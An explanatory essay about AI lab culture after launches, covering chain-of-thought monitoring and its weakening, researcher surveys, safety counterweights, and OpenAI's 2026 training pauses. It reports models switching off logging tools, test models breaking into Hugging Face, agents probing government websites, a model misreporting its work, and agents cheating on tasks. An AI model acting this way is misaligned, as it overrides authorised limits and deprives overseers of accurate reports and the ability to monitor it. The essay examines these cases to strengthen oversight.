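OpenAI published two posts on Sunday, 6 September, one of them about productivity, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI's AI agents now put in 3.1 days of work for every day its researchers work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day to run them. In the same post, OpenAI admitted that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems design their own successors with little human help.

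The other post, Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), begins in mid-2023, when a project called RLSlow produced the first results showing that OpenAI could train models to reason at length. Pachocki and a colleague, Szymon, stayed at the office all night. He writes that they were trying to accept that they would see machines smarter than themselves in their lifetime, and wondering how to alert people, rather than thinking about the "incredible benchmark numbers". This is a clear case of a milestone frightening the people who achieved it, although Pachocki wrote about it three years later. The work continued, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024.

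Pachocki's main concern in 2026 was chain-of-thought monitoring, a safety method in which people or software can read the steps a reasoning model writes out before it acts. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the model for these steps, so that training doesn't teach it to hide bad intentions. The engineer with the four odd runs, for example, could read why the model had switched off its logging tool.

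He gives three reasons why the method is getting weaker. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI does have to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also solve harder problems without writing any reasoning down. If a model did that, the engineer might open the four runs and find no explanation.

Pachocki called Astra "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that every lab's safety methods were still too weak to justify building bigger models "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the industry had shared safety standards, which he wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce. Mink pointed out in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki's essay gave no measurable trigger for a pause, no duration and no agreed way to enforce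 one.

Two days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was leaving the industry. Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026) quotes his view that by the end of 2027 "things could be out of control already".

### Holding both at once

Mink found the change from Thursday's confidence to Sunday's warning "jarring". But Pachocki probably did not change his mind over the weekend. He had already raised the monitoring problem at the launch briefing, and he had probably started such a long essay before then. Brockman and Pachocki also agreed on most of the facts. Both thought Astra was better aligned than earlier models and expected safety to limit how fast OpenAI could go.

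Brockman and Pachocki differed in how prepared they thought people were. Brockman said that OpenAI had been preparing for safety to become the bottleneck, and that he could see a way to make models easier to monitor. Pachocki was "concerned no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. The statements don't quite contradict each other, because Brockman was thinking of one company while Pachocki was thinking of the whole world. But a junior employee who read both that weekend could have felt reassured or alarmed, depending on which she trusted more.

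The essay shows that a launch doesn't silence all serious worry at a lab, at least for someone as senior as Pachocki. It can't show how the launch affected anyone else. As chief scientist, he can publish his fears on the company's website, but an engineer who tests models has to decide whether to raise hers while her colleagues are celebrating.

In a 2026 interview with Alex Kantrowitz, transcribed by Versolexis, Brockman said that his "scariest moment at OpenAI" was a holiday party after the launch of ChatGPT, because he sensed a mood of "we won". It was apparently the same party at which Sutskever led the chant of "Feel the AGI". Brockman's account is rare first-hand evidence that a party made people complacent. But he feared complacency about competitors with more money and staff, and the remedy for that is to work faster, which would leave even less time to read odd test runs.

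### What researchers tell surveys

Most researchers never publish an essay about their fears, so surveys are a better guide to what they think. Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences how much more or less society should prioritise AI safety research than it did at the time. They defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its abilities. Baobao Zhang and colleagues put the question to a new sample in 2019 and published the results in 2021, and Grace's group asked it again in 2022 and 2023.

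| Date of survey | Researchers who took part | Share who wanted safety research prioritised more |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 48% |
| Autumn 2019 | 524 | 68% |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 69% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 70% |

Nearly all of the rise came before GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the share hardly changed as those models came out. This seems to count against the idea that milestones raise concern, but the question asks whether researchers want more than the present level. If society was paying more attention to safety in 2023 than in 2019, a researcher who still wanted more in 2023 was asking for a higher level than before.

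The last two surveys, in 2022 and 2023, come closest to a before-and-after comparison for a major release, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between them. The year by which researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. But the median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% both times.

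Perhaps the researchers thought that safety was improving as fast as capability. Or many may have changed their minds without changing the median. Five per cent is a popular answer because it is a round number people use to mean "unlikely but worth worrying about". If 20% of respondents went from 1% to 3% and another 20% went from 10% to 25%, the median would not change.

Wording also affects the answers. In the 2023 survey, some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely than the first. If a few words can double the median answer, a survey like this is unlikely to detect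 the effect of a celebration that lowers it by one percentage point.

These surveys mostly drew new samples each time and did not focus on the staff of leading labs. A Pew Research Center survey published in 2025 came a little closer by comparing experts at companies with those at universities. Pew questioned 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October 2024. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Company staff may know more about their employers' precautions. They may also be loyal, or have joined a company because they already trusted it. Most of the company experts surveyed presumably worked outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

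Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests that some researchers are calm because they haven't come across the arguments for worrying. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal would have reasons to gain power and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. They may never have had much reason to estimate the risk, so they could be calm without a launch party having changed their estimate.

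No published survey appears to have asked the same lab employees about danger before and after a launch. The project best suited to doing so is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has regularly surveyed the same few hundred experts since 2025, including some from AI companies. Its questions are mainly about AI's progress and effects. Adding a couple of questions about risk and recording the date of each answer would show whether participants' risk estimates dip after their own employer's launches.

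### Rising for years and falling for a week

Concern can increase over several years even if every celebration reduces it. Suppose an engineer's estimate of the risk falls by one percentage point in each launch week, then rises by one and a half points over the next three months as she reads test results. If her lab launches four models a year, her estimate rises by two points annually. An annual survey would show the increase from 5% to 7% to 9%, but not the eight falls. Those falls could still matter, because they would come just when the lab was choosing how closely to watch its new model.

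People may also get used to a danger they still believe is real. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) quotes Altman in its headline as saying "You get used to anything". He was talking about the strain of the job, but a researcher could get used to a 10% risk of catastrophe in the same way.

### Why worried people may hurry

Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous can conclude that their lab should build it faster. Pachocki writes that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other people's AI. Kahn noticed that this was circular, since it makes more powerful AI the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. Pachocki also warns that the argument must not become an excuse for recklessness.

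Greater fear of disaster can be a sound reason for a lab to carry on, depending on the numbers. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of disaster at 20% if her lab stops and leaves the field to less careful rivals, and at 18% if it continues. If a frightening new result doubles both estimates, to 40% and 36%, the benefit of continuing also doubles, from two percentage points to four.

This calculation depends on her belief that her own lab makes things safer. If the lab actually makes a disaster slightly more likely, her growing fear should lead her to stop. A launch party may barely change her opinion of AI in general, but it is very likely to improve her opinion of her colleagues. A survey with questions only about the danger of AI would not detect the second change.

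There is also a gap between wanting more safety research and doing it. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, found that only about 2% of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety, although most of the researchers surveyed in those years wanted society to prioritize it more. There was a similar gap at OpenAI. In July 2023 it promised Sutskever's Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured, but Fortune reported the following year that the team never received it.

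Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, admired Pachocki's warning and wished that more of OpenAI's communications were like it. But he noted that the company was steering its research towards recursive self-improvement, which Pachocki wanted everyone to approach with extreme caution. Pachocki himself says that the company is taking this direction, and he considers it the only way to stay at the frontier.

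### Alarm as promotion

Some people don't believe the alarm. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said in 2023 that large technology companies were spreading fears of human extinction because they would rather not compete with free, open models. Strict licensing rules would be expensive for a small rival, but a company like Google could afford them. Fear can also work as advertising, since customers may assume that a model powerful enough to be dangerous can also do ordinary office work.

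Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (roughly, "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of braking on AI scare us", 2026) responds to Pachocki's essay from China's point of view. It argues that international coordination, outside audits and compulsory standards would write the leaders' advantage into law, and that anyone who slows down while behind will never catch up. It also mentions the old suspicion that antivirus companies write the viruses.

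The incentive is real, but it doesn't explain everything Pachocki wrote. His most specific admission was that OpenAI is losing its main way of checking what its models intend, which doesn't help sell Astra to a company deciding whether to let it use its computers. A person can also be both sincere and self-interested. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, called the leading labs "lousy messengers" on safety but thought ignoring them would be foolish.

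Private messages are a better test of sincerity than public essays. In a 2017 email to Elon Musk and Altman, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid "an AGI dictatorship". OpenAI had no product to promote at the time, and the email became public only because Musk later sued the company. Employees' complaints about Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4o also suggest that employees sound more alarmed in private than their companies do in public. If alarm were mainly a sales technique, the opposite should be true.

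## Counterweights that organisations have tried

Many researchers who feared AI kept building it, so worry alone doesn't make an organisation careful. A counterweight is a practice meant to keep people aware of danger when their group is celebrating success or hurrying to launch. Some remind people of past disasters, while others change how people judge a plan, who may stop it, or which results the group praises.

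### Rituals about danger

Since 1925, engineering graduates in Canada have attended a private ceremony at which they promise not to let bad workmanship or faulty material pass. Each receives a plain metal ring for the little finger of the writing hand, where it rubs against the desk as they work. Herbert Haultain, a professor of mining engineering, proposed the ceremony, and Rudyard Kipling wrote the words. Engineers still tell a false story that the first rings came from the wreck of the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed during construction in 1907 and killed 75 workers.

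In Randall Collins's theory, the ring could become a sacred object just as a laptop sticker can, except that it stands for a duty instead of a product. Wearers would then get angry with a colleague who skips a test, not with one who reports a bad result. Nobody seems to have tested this. Comparing engineers with and without the ring would be difficult because nearly all Canadian engineering graduates take part. They also need a licence to practise on their own, so a good safety record might be due to the licence instead of the ring.

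The Quebec Bridge also shows that a sense of duty isn't enough without the authority to act on it. In August 1907, engineers at the site noticed that some of the steel was bending. One of them, who didn't have the authority to stop the work himself, went to New York to consult the project's senior engineer. The senior engineer wanted the work to stop, but his message didn't reach the site before the bridge collapsed.

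NASA holds a Day of Remembrance every January for the crews of *Challenger*, *Columbia* and Apollo 1, whose three astronauts died in a launch pad fire in 1967. NASA lost *Columbia* 17 years and four days after *Challenger*. Few people who worked on the Shuttle could have forgotten the first accident, but they remembered burnt rubber seals and cold weather, and the second accident began with foam insulation. The loss of *Columbia* suggests that remembering a disaster is not enough to prevent the next one, though it is not evidence against the ceremony itself, which NASA made annual only after that accident.

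We can't learn much from the safe flights that followed either. NASA flew the Shuttle another 22 times before retiring it. If the risk had stayed at the historical rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of all 22 returning safely would still have been about 67%.

NASA also runs a lessons-learned programme about the three accidents at the Kennedy Space Center, where employees can see recovered wreckage and hear what engineers believed before each accident. This seems more useful than laying a wreath, because a young engineer can compare the old reasoning with her own. NASA's older database of lessons had less success. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board heard that engineers consulted it only occasionally, and in 2012 the agency's inspector general found that project managers rarely used it. NASA doesn't appear to have published any measure of how the wreckage programme affects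 decisions.

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* describes a ritual about the danger of AI that Ilya Sutskever led at an OpenAI retreat in September 2022, before the company released ChatGPT. He showed the company's senior scientists a wooden effigy and said it represented an AGI that OpenAI had built and thought was good, until they discovered it was deceiving them. He said it was their duty to destroy it, then set it on fire.

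Burning the effigy rehearsed a decision as well as a mood, which few ceremonies do. But it left out the hard parts of that decision, such as how much evidence of deception would be enough and who would give the order. Burning an effigy also costs a company far less than abandoning a product. Four years later, OpenAI cancelled a model that had become more deceptive in tests. Sutskever had left by then, and no published account of the cancellation mentions the fire.

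The US Navy combines remembrance with rules. It created a programme called SUBSAFE in response to the loss of the submarine *Thresher*, which sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. SUBSAFE staff go over the sinking in their yearly training, and they also have to document that every part keeping water out of a submarine meets the standard before the submarine can be certified.

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 21 more by now, but it has lost one, the *Scorpion*, in 1968. *Unsafe at any AUC* points out that the Navy had cut safety work from the *Scorpion*'s overhaul to return it to sea sooner. Submarines have improved in many other ways since 1963, so SUBSAFE doesn't explain the whole improvement. Its record is still much better than that of any ceremony by itself, and the Navy achieved it under real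 pressure to keep its ships at sea.

### Imagining failure in advance

The psychologist Gary Klein described the pre-mortem in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. Before a project starts, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete, and the leader looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

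The method changes what it means to raise a problem. If the engineer mentions her four odd runs at the launch party, she is criticising her colleagues' work. But when her team leader has just asked the team to imagine that the company had to withdraw the model next March, and to explain why, she is answering his question, and a colleague who can't think of a reason looks less clever than she does.

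Klein supported the method with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. They asked people to explain events, and varied whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when the event was certain. Placing it in the past made little difference. The researchers counted and classified the reasons but did not measure whether they correctly predicted anything. The study therefore doesn't support Klein's claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, a figure many business writers have repeated.

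A longer list of reasons may still help, since a team can't guard against a fault that nobody has thought of. But if the team adds three far-fetched reasons to a list of ten, the list takes longer to read and is no more useful.

In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the pre-mortem. They gave 178 people a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic and had different groups evaluate it using either a pre-mortem or another method, such as listing its weaknesses or listing both its strengths and weaknesses. The pre-mortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than the other methods did.

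Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Suppose a pre-mortem lowers a team's confidence that a launch will be safe from 90% to 70%. The new estimate is more accurate if the true chance is 65%, but less accurate if it is 95%. Nobody carried out the flu plan, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the pre-mortem made people's confidence more or less accurate. A better test would use many plans with known outcomes and check whether pre-mortems lower confidence more in the ones that failed.

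A pre-mortem also needs to happen early. If a team holds one a month before a launch, it can still run any extra tests the discussion shows are needed. By the time guests have accepted invitations to the celebration, the team will mostly identify problems it is too late to address.

### Getting near misses noticed

In a 2016 study by Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley, Peter Madsen and Edward Rogers, people were more likely to recognise a near miss when the organisation stressed how important the project was and how much it valued safety.

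This suggests that celebrations could help. Staff already hear in launch speeches that their work matters enormously. If the chief executive also described a fault that testers had caught by luck, that sense of importance might make people look harder for the next one. They would hear only that the project was important and going well if she mentioned just the scores.

Airlines offer some evidence from outside the laboratory. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied American carriers from 1990 to 2007 and found that their safety improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses with obvious danger, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning. So a company with a good system for learning from incidents can still fail to learn from near misses that don't look dangerous.

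An AI lab could list what counts as a near miss before testing starts, so that engineers don't have to persuade anyone that one matters. If the list includes "the model switches off any monitoring tool", an engineer who sees this happen in four runs only has to report them. However, the list would leave out dangers that nobody had foreseen, which are the ones a new model is most likely to bring.

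### People who can say no

After the *Columbia* accident, investigators recommended that NASA give technical decisions to people who did not answer to the managers responsible for the schedule. In a public test of the new arrangement in June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both refused to approve the next Shuttle flight because foam might still come off part of the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and *Discovery* took off on the Fourth of July.

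The flight went well, but that proves very little. The two men had not tried to block it, because a crew with a damaged Shuttle could have taken shelter on the space station. Unlike the engineers who had worried about *Challenger*, they put their objection on record, and the person at the top knew about it when he made the decision.

Other channels protect the person who speaks. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. NASA runs the system because pilots didn't trust the regulator, which can take away their licences. An AI engineer who reports a problem to the executive in charge of the launch is in much the same position as a pilot reporting to the regulator.

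Some organisations appoint an official critic instead. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues in which a devil's advocate had limited effect, especially if the others knew the person was only playing a part. A real dissenter is more effective, but needs independence, access to the evidence and some influence over the decision.

Large websites use a more mechanical solution called an error budget, the amount of failure that the engineers who run a service and its managers agree to tolerate. If the service is meant to work 99.9% of the time, the budget is about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Once the team has used that up, it stops launching new features until the service is reliable again. Managers can overrule this, but they have to explain why afterwards.

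The error budget works because everyone agreed to it before there was a particular launch to defend. It also makes permission to launch depend on recent failures, which a team can't offset by celebrating its successes. But websites fail often enough for engineers to measure downtime in minutes. An AI lab can't set a monthly budget for catastrophes, so it would have to count lesser events, such as how often a model gets round a restriction.

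### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems and took the company's officials by surprise, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI then stopped its work several times in two months.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet |
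| 7 August | Slowed work on Astra because the model might have "Critical" hacking ability |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| 25 September | Paused training of its latest models |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

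The paused training was reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results on practice tasks. OpenAI said the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It strengthened the barriers around its test environments and extended its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Monitoring now takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. This is a rare public measure of attention to safety, and outsiders could track it from year to year.

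OpenAI also changed how staff respond to alarms. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If 99 of every 100 alarms were false, people who dismissed them all would be right 99% of the time and would soon get used to doing it. Under the new rule, they have to find a reason each time and pause if they are uncertain, whereas *Challenger*'s last launch went ahead despite uncertainty the night before.

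The rule works only if people or machines can carry it out, and the monitoring failure OpenAI disclosed shows that an alert doesn't always stop a model.

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the September pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. The company said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. Three days later it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October.

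Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the cancellation in Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). The new model was less lazy than its predecessor, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and telling them accurately what it had done.

### What made stopping possible

OpenAI's safety framework, first published in 2023, required the company to slow development of a model with Critical abilities until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI wrote that rule before Astra existed, when nobody's bonus or celebration depended on the model. The company also acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level. It said only that it "cannot rule out" that level, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI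 tightens controls* on Congressman Ted Lieu's website.

The framework explains the September cancellation less easily, because Jain's reasons concerned the model's honesty and obedience more than its abilities. Tests that can block a model may have mattered more in that decision. OpenAI's safety overview for the first Astra describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. OpenAI's own researchers mattered too, because they had raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra during testing (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

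Outside pressure is another likely cause. Hugging Face was a separate company, so OpenAI couldn't treat the break-in as a private matter. Members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July, and Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes OpenAI telling reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That may be true of the safeguards it had already planned. But OpenAI paused some work immediately after the July incident, and its September pause also followed a disclosure, so embarrassment probably affected the timing.

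Stopping was also easier than it might have been. OpenAI had not announced a public date for GPT-6.1 Astra, and its customers already had GPT-6 Astra, released less than four weeks earlier. The company went on to release two smaller models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). It also had other achievements to announce at its developer conference the next day, including the "research intern". By contrast, when OpenAI tested GPT-4o in 2024, it had already set the launch date and sent out invitations to the launch party. A lab that wants its testers to be able to say no should probably finish testing before it announces a date for the launch or the party.

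The decision still had drawbacks. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic, and that losing a model just before the conference would hurt.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to stop. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, argued that for AI companies "safety is the product", because nobody will keep paying for unreliable agents. This argument fits GPT-6.1 Astra well, since a customer would soon notice an agent that lied about its work. It is less reassuring about dangers that customers never see, since a model that helped one user in ten million make a weapon would seem reliable to the rest.

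The rule, the tests, the pressure and the low cost were all present at once, so the case doesn't show which of them OpenAI could have done without. It does show that a lab can still stop after a celebration, since the cancellation came less than four weeks after the company's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

### How much the pauses achieved

Cancelling a launch protects customers, but the models that broke into Hugging Face had never been released. A review on launch day would have come too late to prevent the break-in. This supports OpenAI's decision to test models before its own staff use them and to monitor them during training.

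The pauses were also short. OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after announcing it was on hold, and released Astra six days after that. A commentator on the forum LessWrong thought such pauses would not mean much if a company could train a better model in about a week. A short pause can still be worthwhile if the company uses it to fix something, as OpenAI says it did, but we can infer little from its length about how worried anyone was.

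If a lab pauses every few months, pausing becomes less embarrassing, and an engineer may find it easier to ask for a pause. Pauses could also become a routine in which the company announces one, receives praise and carries on as before. Counting the changes made during each pause would help outsiders tell whether this has happened.

OpenAI began rewriting its framework just as its models were reaching the limits in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had good reason to, since most of the text dated from 2023 and the company wanted it to cover training as well as release. But a rule loses much of its value if a company can change it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Barkett and colleagues propose comparing successive frameworks, which would show whether the new version is stricter.

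Anthropic looked at similar dangers but, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), said in August that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Readers can't easily tell whether Anthropic had better safeguards or was less cautious that month, because each company judged itself.

Jackson objects to this. He thought OpenAI had made the right call, but that no private company should decide whether a dangerous product is safe enough to release. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, a rival could take advantage of the delay. He wants governments to assess models before release. The decision would then be made by people who don't take part in the company's celebrations, though they would need enough expertise and access to avoid relying on the company's own tests, as the aviation regulator relied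 on Boeing's.

OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days after the cancellation. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on deception. The launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has seven sections, of which safety and alignment is the sixth and pricing the last. Early testers complained that the model sometimes got stuck in loops or stopped before finishing a task, and Keverenge reports that OpenAI thought some of them had missed last-minute improvements. Late changes can be a problem for safety testers too, because they may have tested a slightly different model from the one customers get.

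### Ranking models by misbehaviour

If people celebrate whatever they can measure, one answer is to measure bad behaviour. Suppose an outside group tests AI agents from all the leading companies and publicly ranks them by how often they cheat on tasks, from 1% of runs for the best model to 60% for the worst.

A ranking like this gives a team a reason to be proud of finding and fixing faults. It also gives customers a reason to prefer the safer model, which a system card rarely does. The marketing department would have a reason to support the engineer with the four odd runs, because what she discovered might lose the company first place.

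But a model can rank first even if every model in the ranking is dangerous. Even a 1% rate of cheating would give an agent about a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 100 situations like those in the tests. The rate in ordinary work should be lower, since that work would probably offer fewer temptations, but a team celebrating first place has little reason to work out how much lower.

Companies may also improve the score more than the behaviour it is meant to measure, as some carmakers did. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American group that crash-tests cars, began a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Carmakers strengthened their designs and won good ratings. Four years later, the institute tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had done well, and only one would have earned a good rating. Drivers were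 safer, but some manufacturers had protected only the side that the institute rated.

AI developers could do this unintentionally by training a model until it stops cheating in situations like the published ones. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. The group that runs the ranking could reduce both problems by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them often, much as the institute later added a passenger-side test. A lab could help by celebrating only when the model also did well on scenarios nobody there had seen.

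### Whether a culture can be installed

*Unsafe at any AUC* objects more broadly to lists of counterweights. It borrows the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture like an operating system they can install. A safety culture grows out of an organisation's history, its incentives and who has power in it. Adding a pre-mortem or a critic to a company that rewards only launches may do nothing, or may even do harm if people assume that this has dealt with the danger.

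At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, risk staff ran a test that showed rising interest rates could hurt the bank, but the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, interest rates had risen and the bank collapsed.

Hospitals provide the best numbers on this question. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has the team stop before the first cut, confirm the patient and the procedure, and discuss what might go wrong. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after the hospitals introduced the checklist. Ontario then told all its hospitals to use it. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues compared death rates at 101 of them before and after, and found a drop from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily have been chance.

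The results may differ because the first eight hospitals had volunteered and trained their staff, while many in Ontario were just ticking boxes, which would support the objection. But Ontario's hospitals also started with a much lower death rate, so they had less to gain, and the 2009 study had no control group. Together, the two results suggest that a checklist can help, but that ordering people to use one doesn't guarantee a benefit.

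The objection that a practice works only inside a good culture is hard to test, because the practice's defenders can blame every failure on a bad culture. To be testable, the claim has to specify beforehand what the culture needs. *Unsafe at any AUC* comes close to doing this when it argues that permission to speak is not enough, and that an organisation has to agree in advance to treat certain concerns as decisive. A company can put such an agreement in writing, as SUBSAFE's certificates, the error budget and OpenAI's 30-minute rule all do, and none of these depends on everyone having the right attitude at the time.

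### Telling a working safeguard from a ceremony

Even a decisive rule can become a formality that nobody expects to matter. *Unsafe at any AUC* quotes the accounting scholar Michael Power's description of some audits as "expensive but meaningless rituals". A lab can judge a review by whether it has ever stopped a launch, but this could take years. If one launch in ten has a serious fault and a good review catches half of these faults, there is still about a 29% chance that it will stop none of the first 24 launches.

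A quicker method is to plant faults and see who finds them, as airports do with fake weapons. In 2015, American news organisations reported that undercover investigators had got banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screening must have looked thorough to the millions of passengers who had been taking off their shoes.

An AI lab could slip some doctored test runs into the results during a launch week and others during a quiet week. If the reviewers found eight out of ten in the quiet week but three out of ten in the launch week, the lab would know that the launch had reduced their attention, whatever they said about the risk. It would have to tell the reviewers beforehand that such tests happen, and remove the doctored runs before anyone made a decision based on them. Some reviewers would resent the tests, but the engineer might be glad to work somewhere that checked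 whether anyone had opened the other runs.
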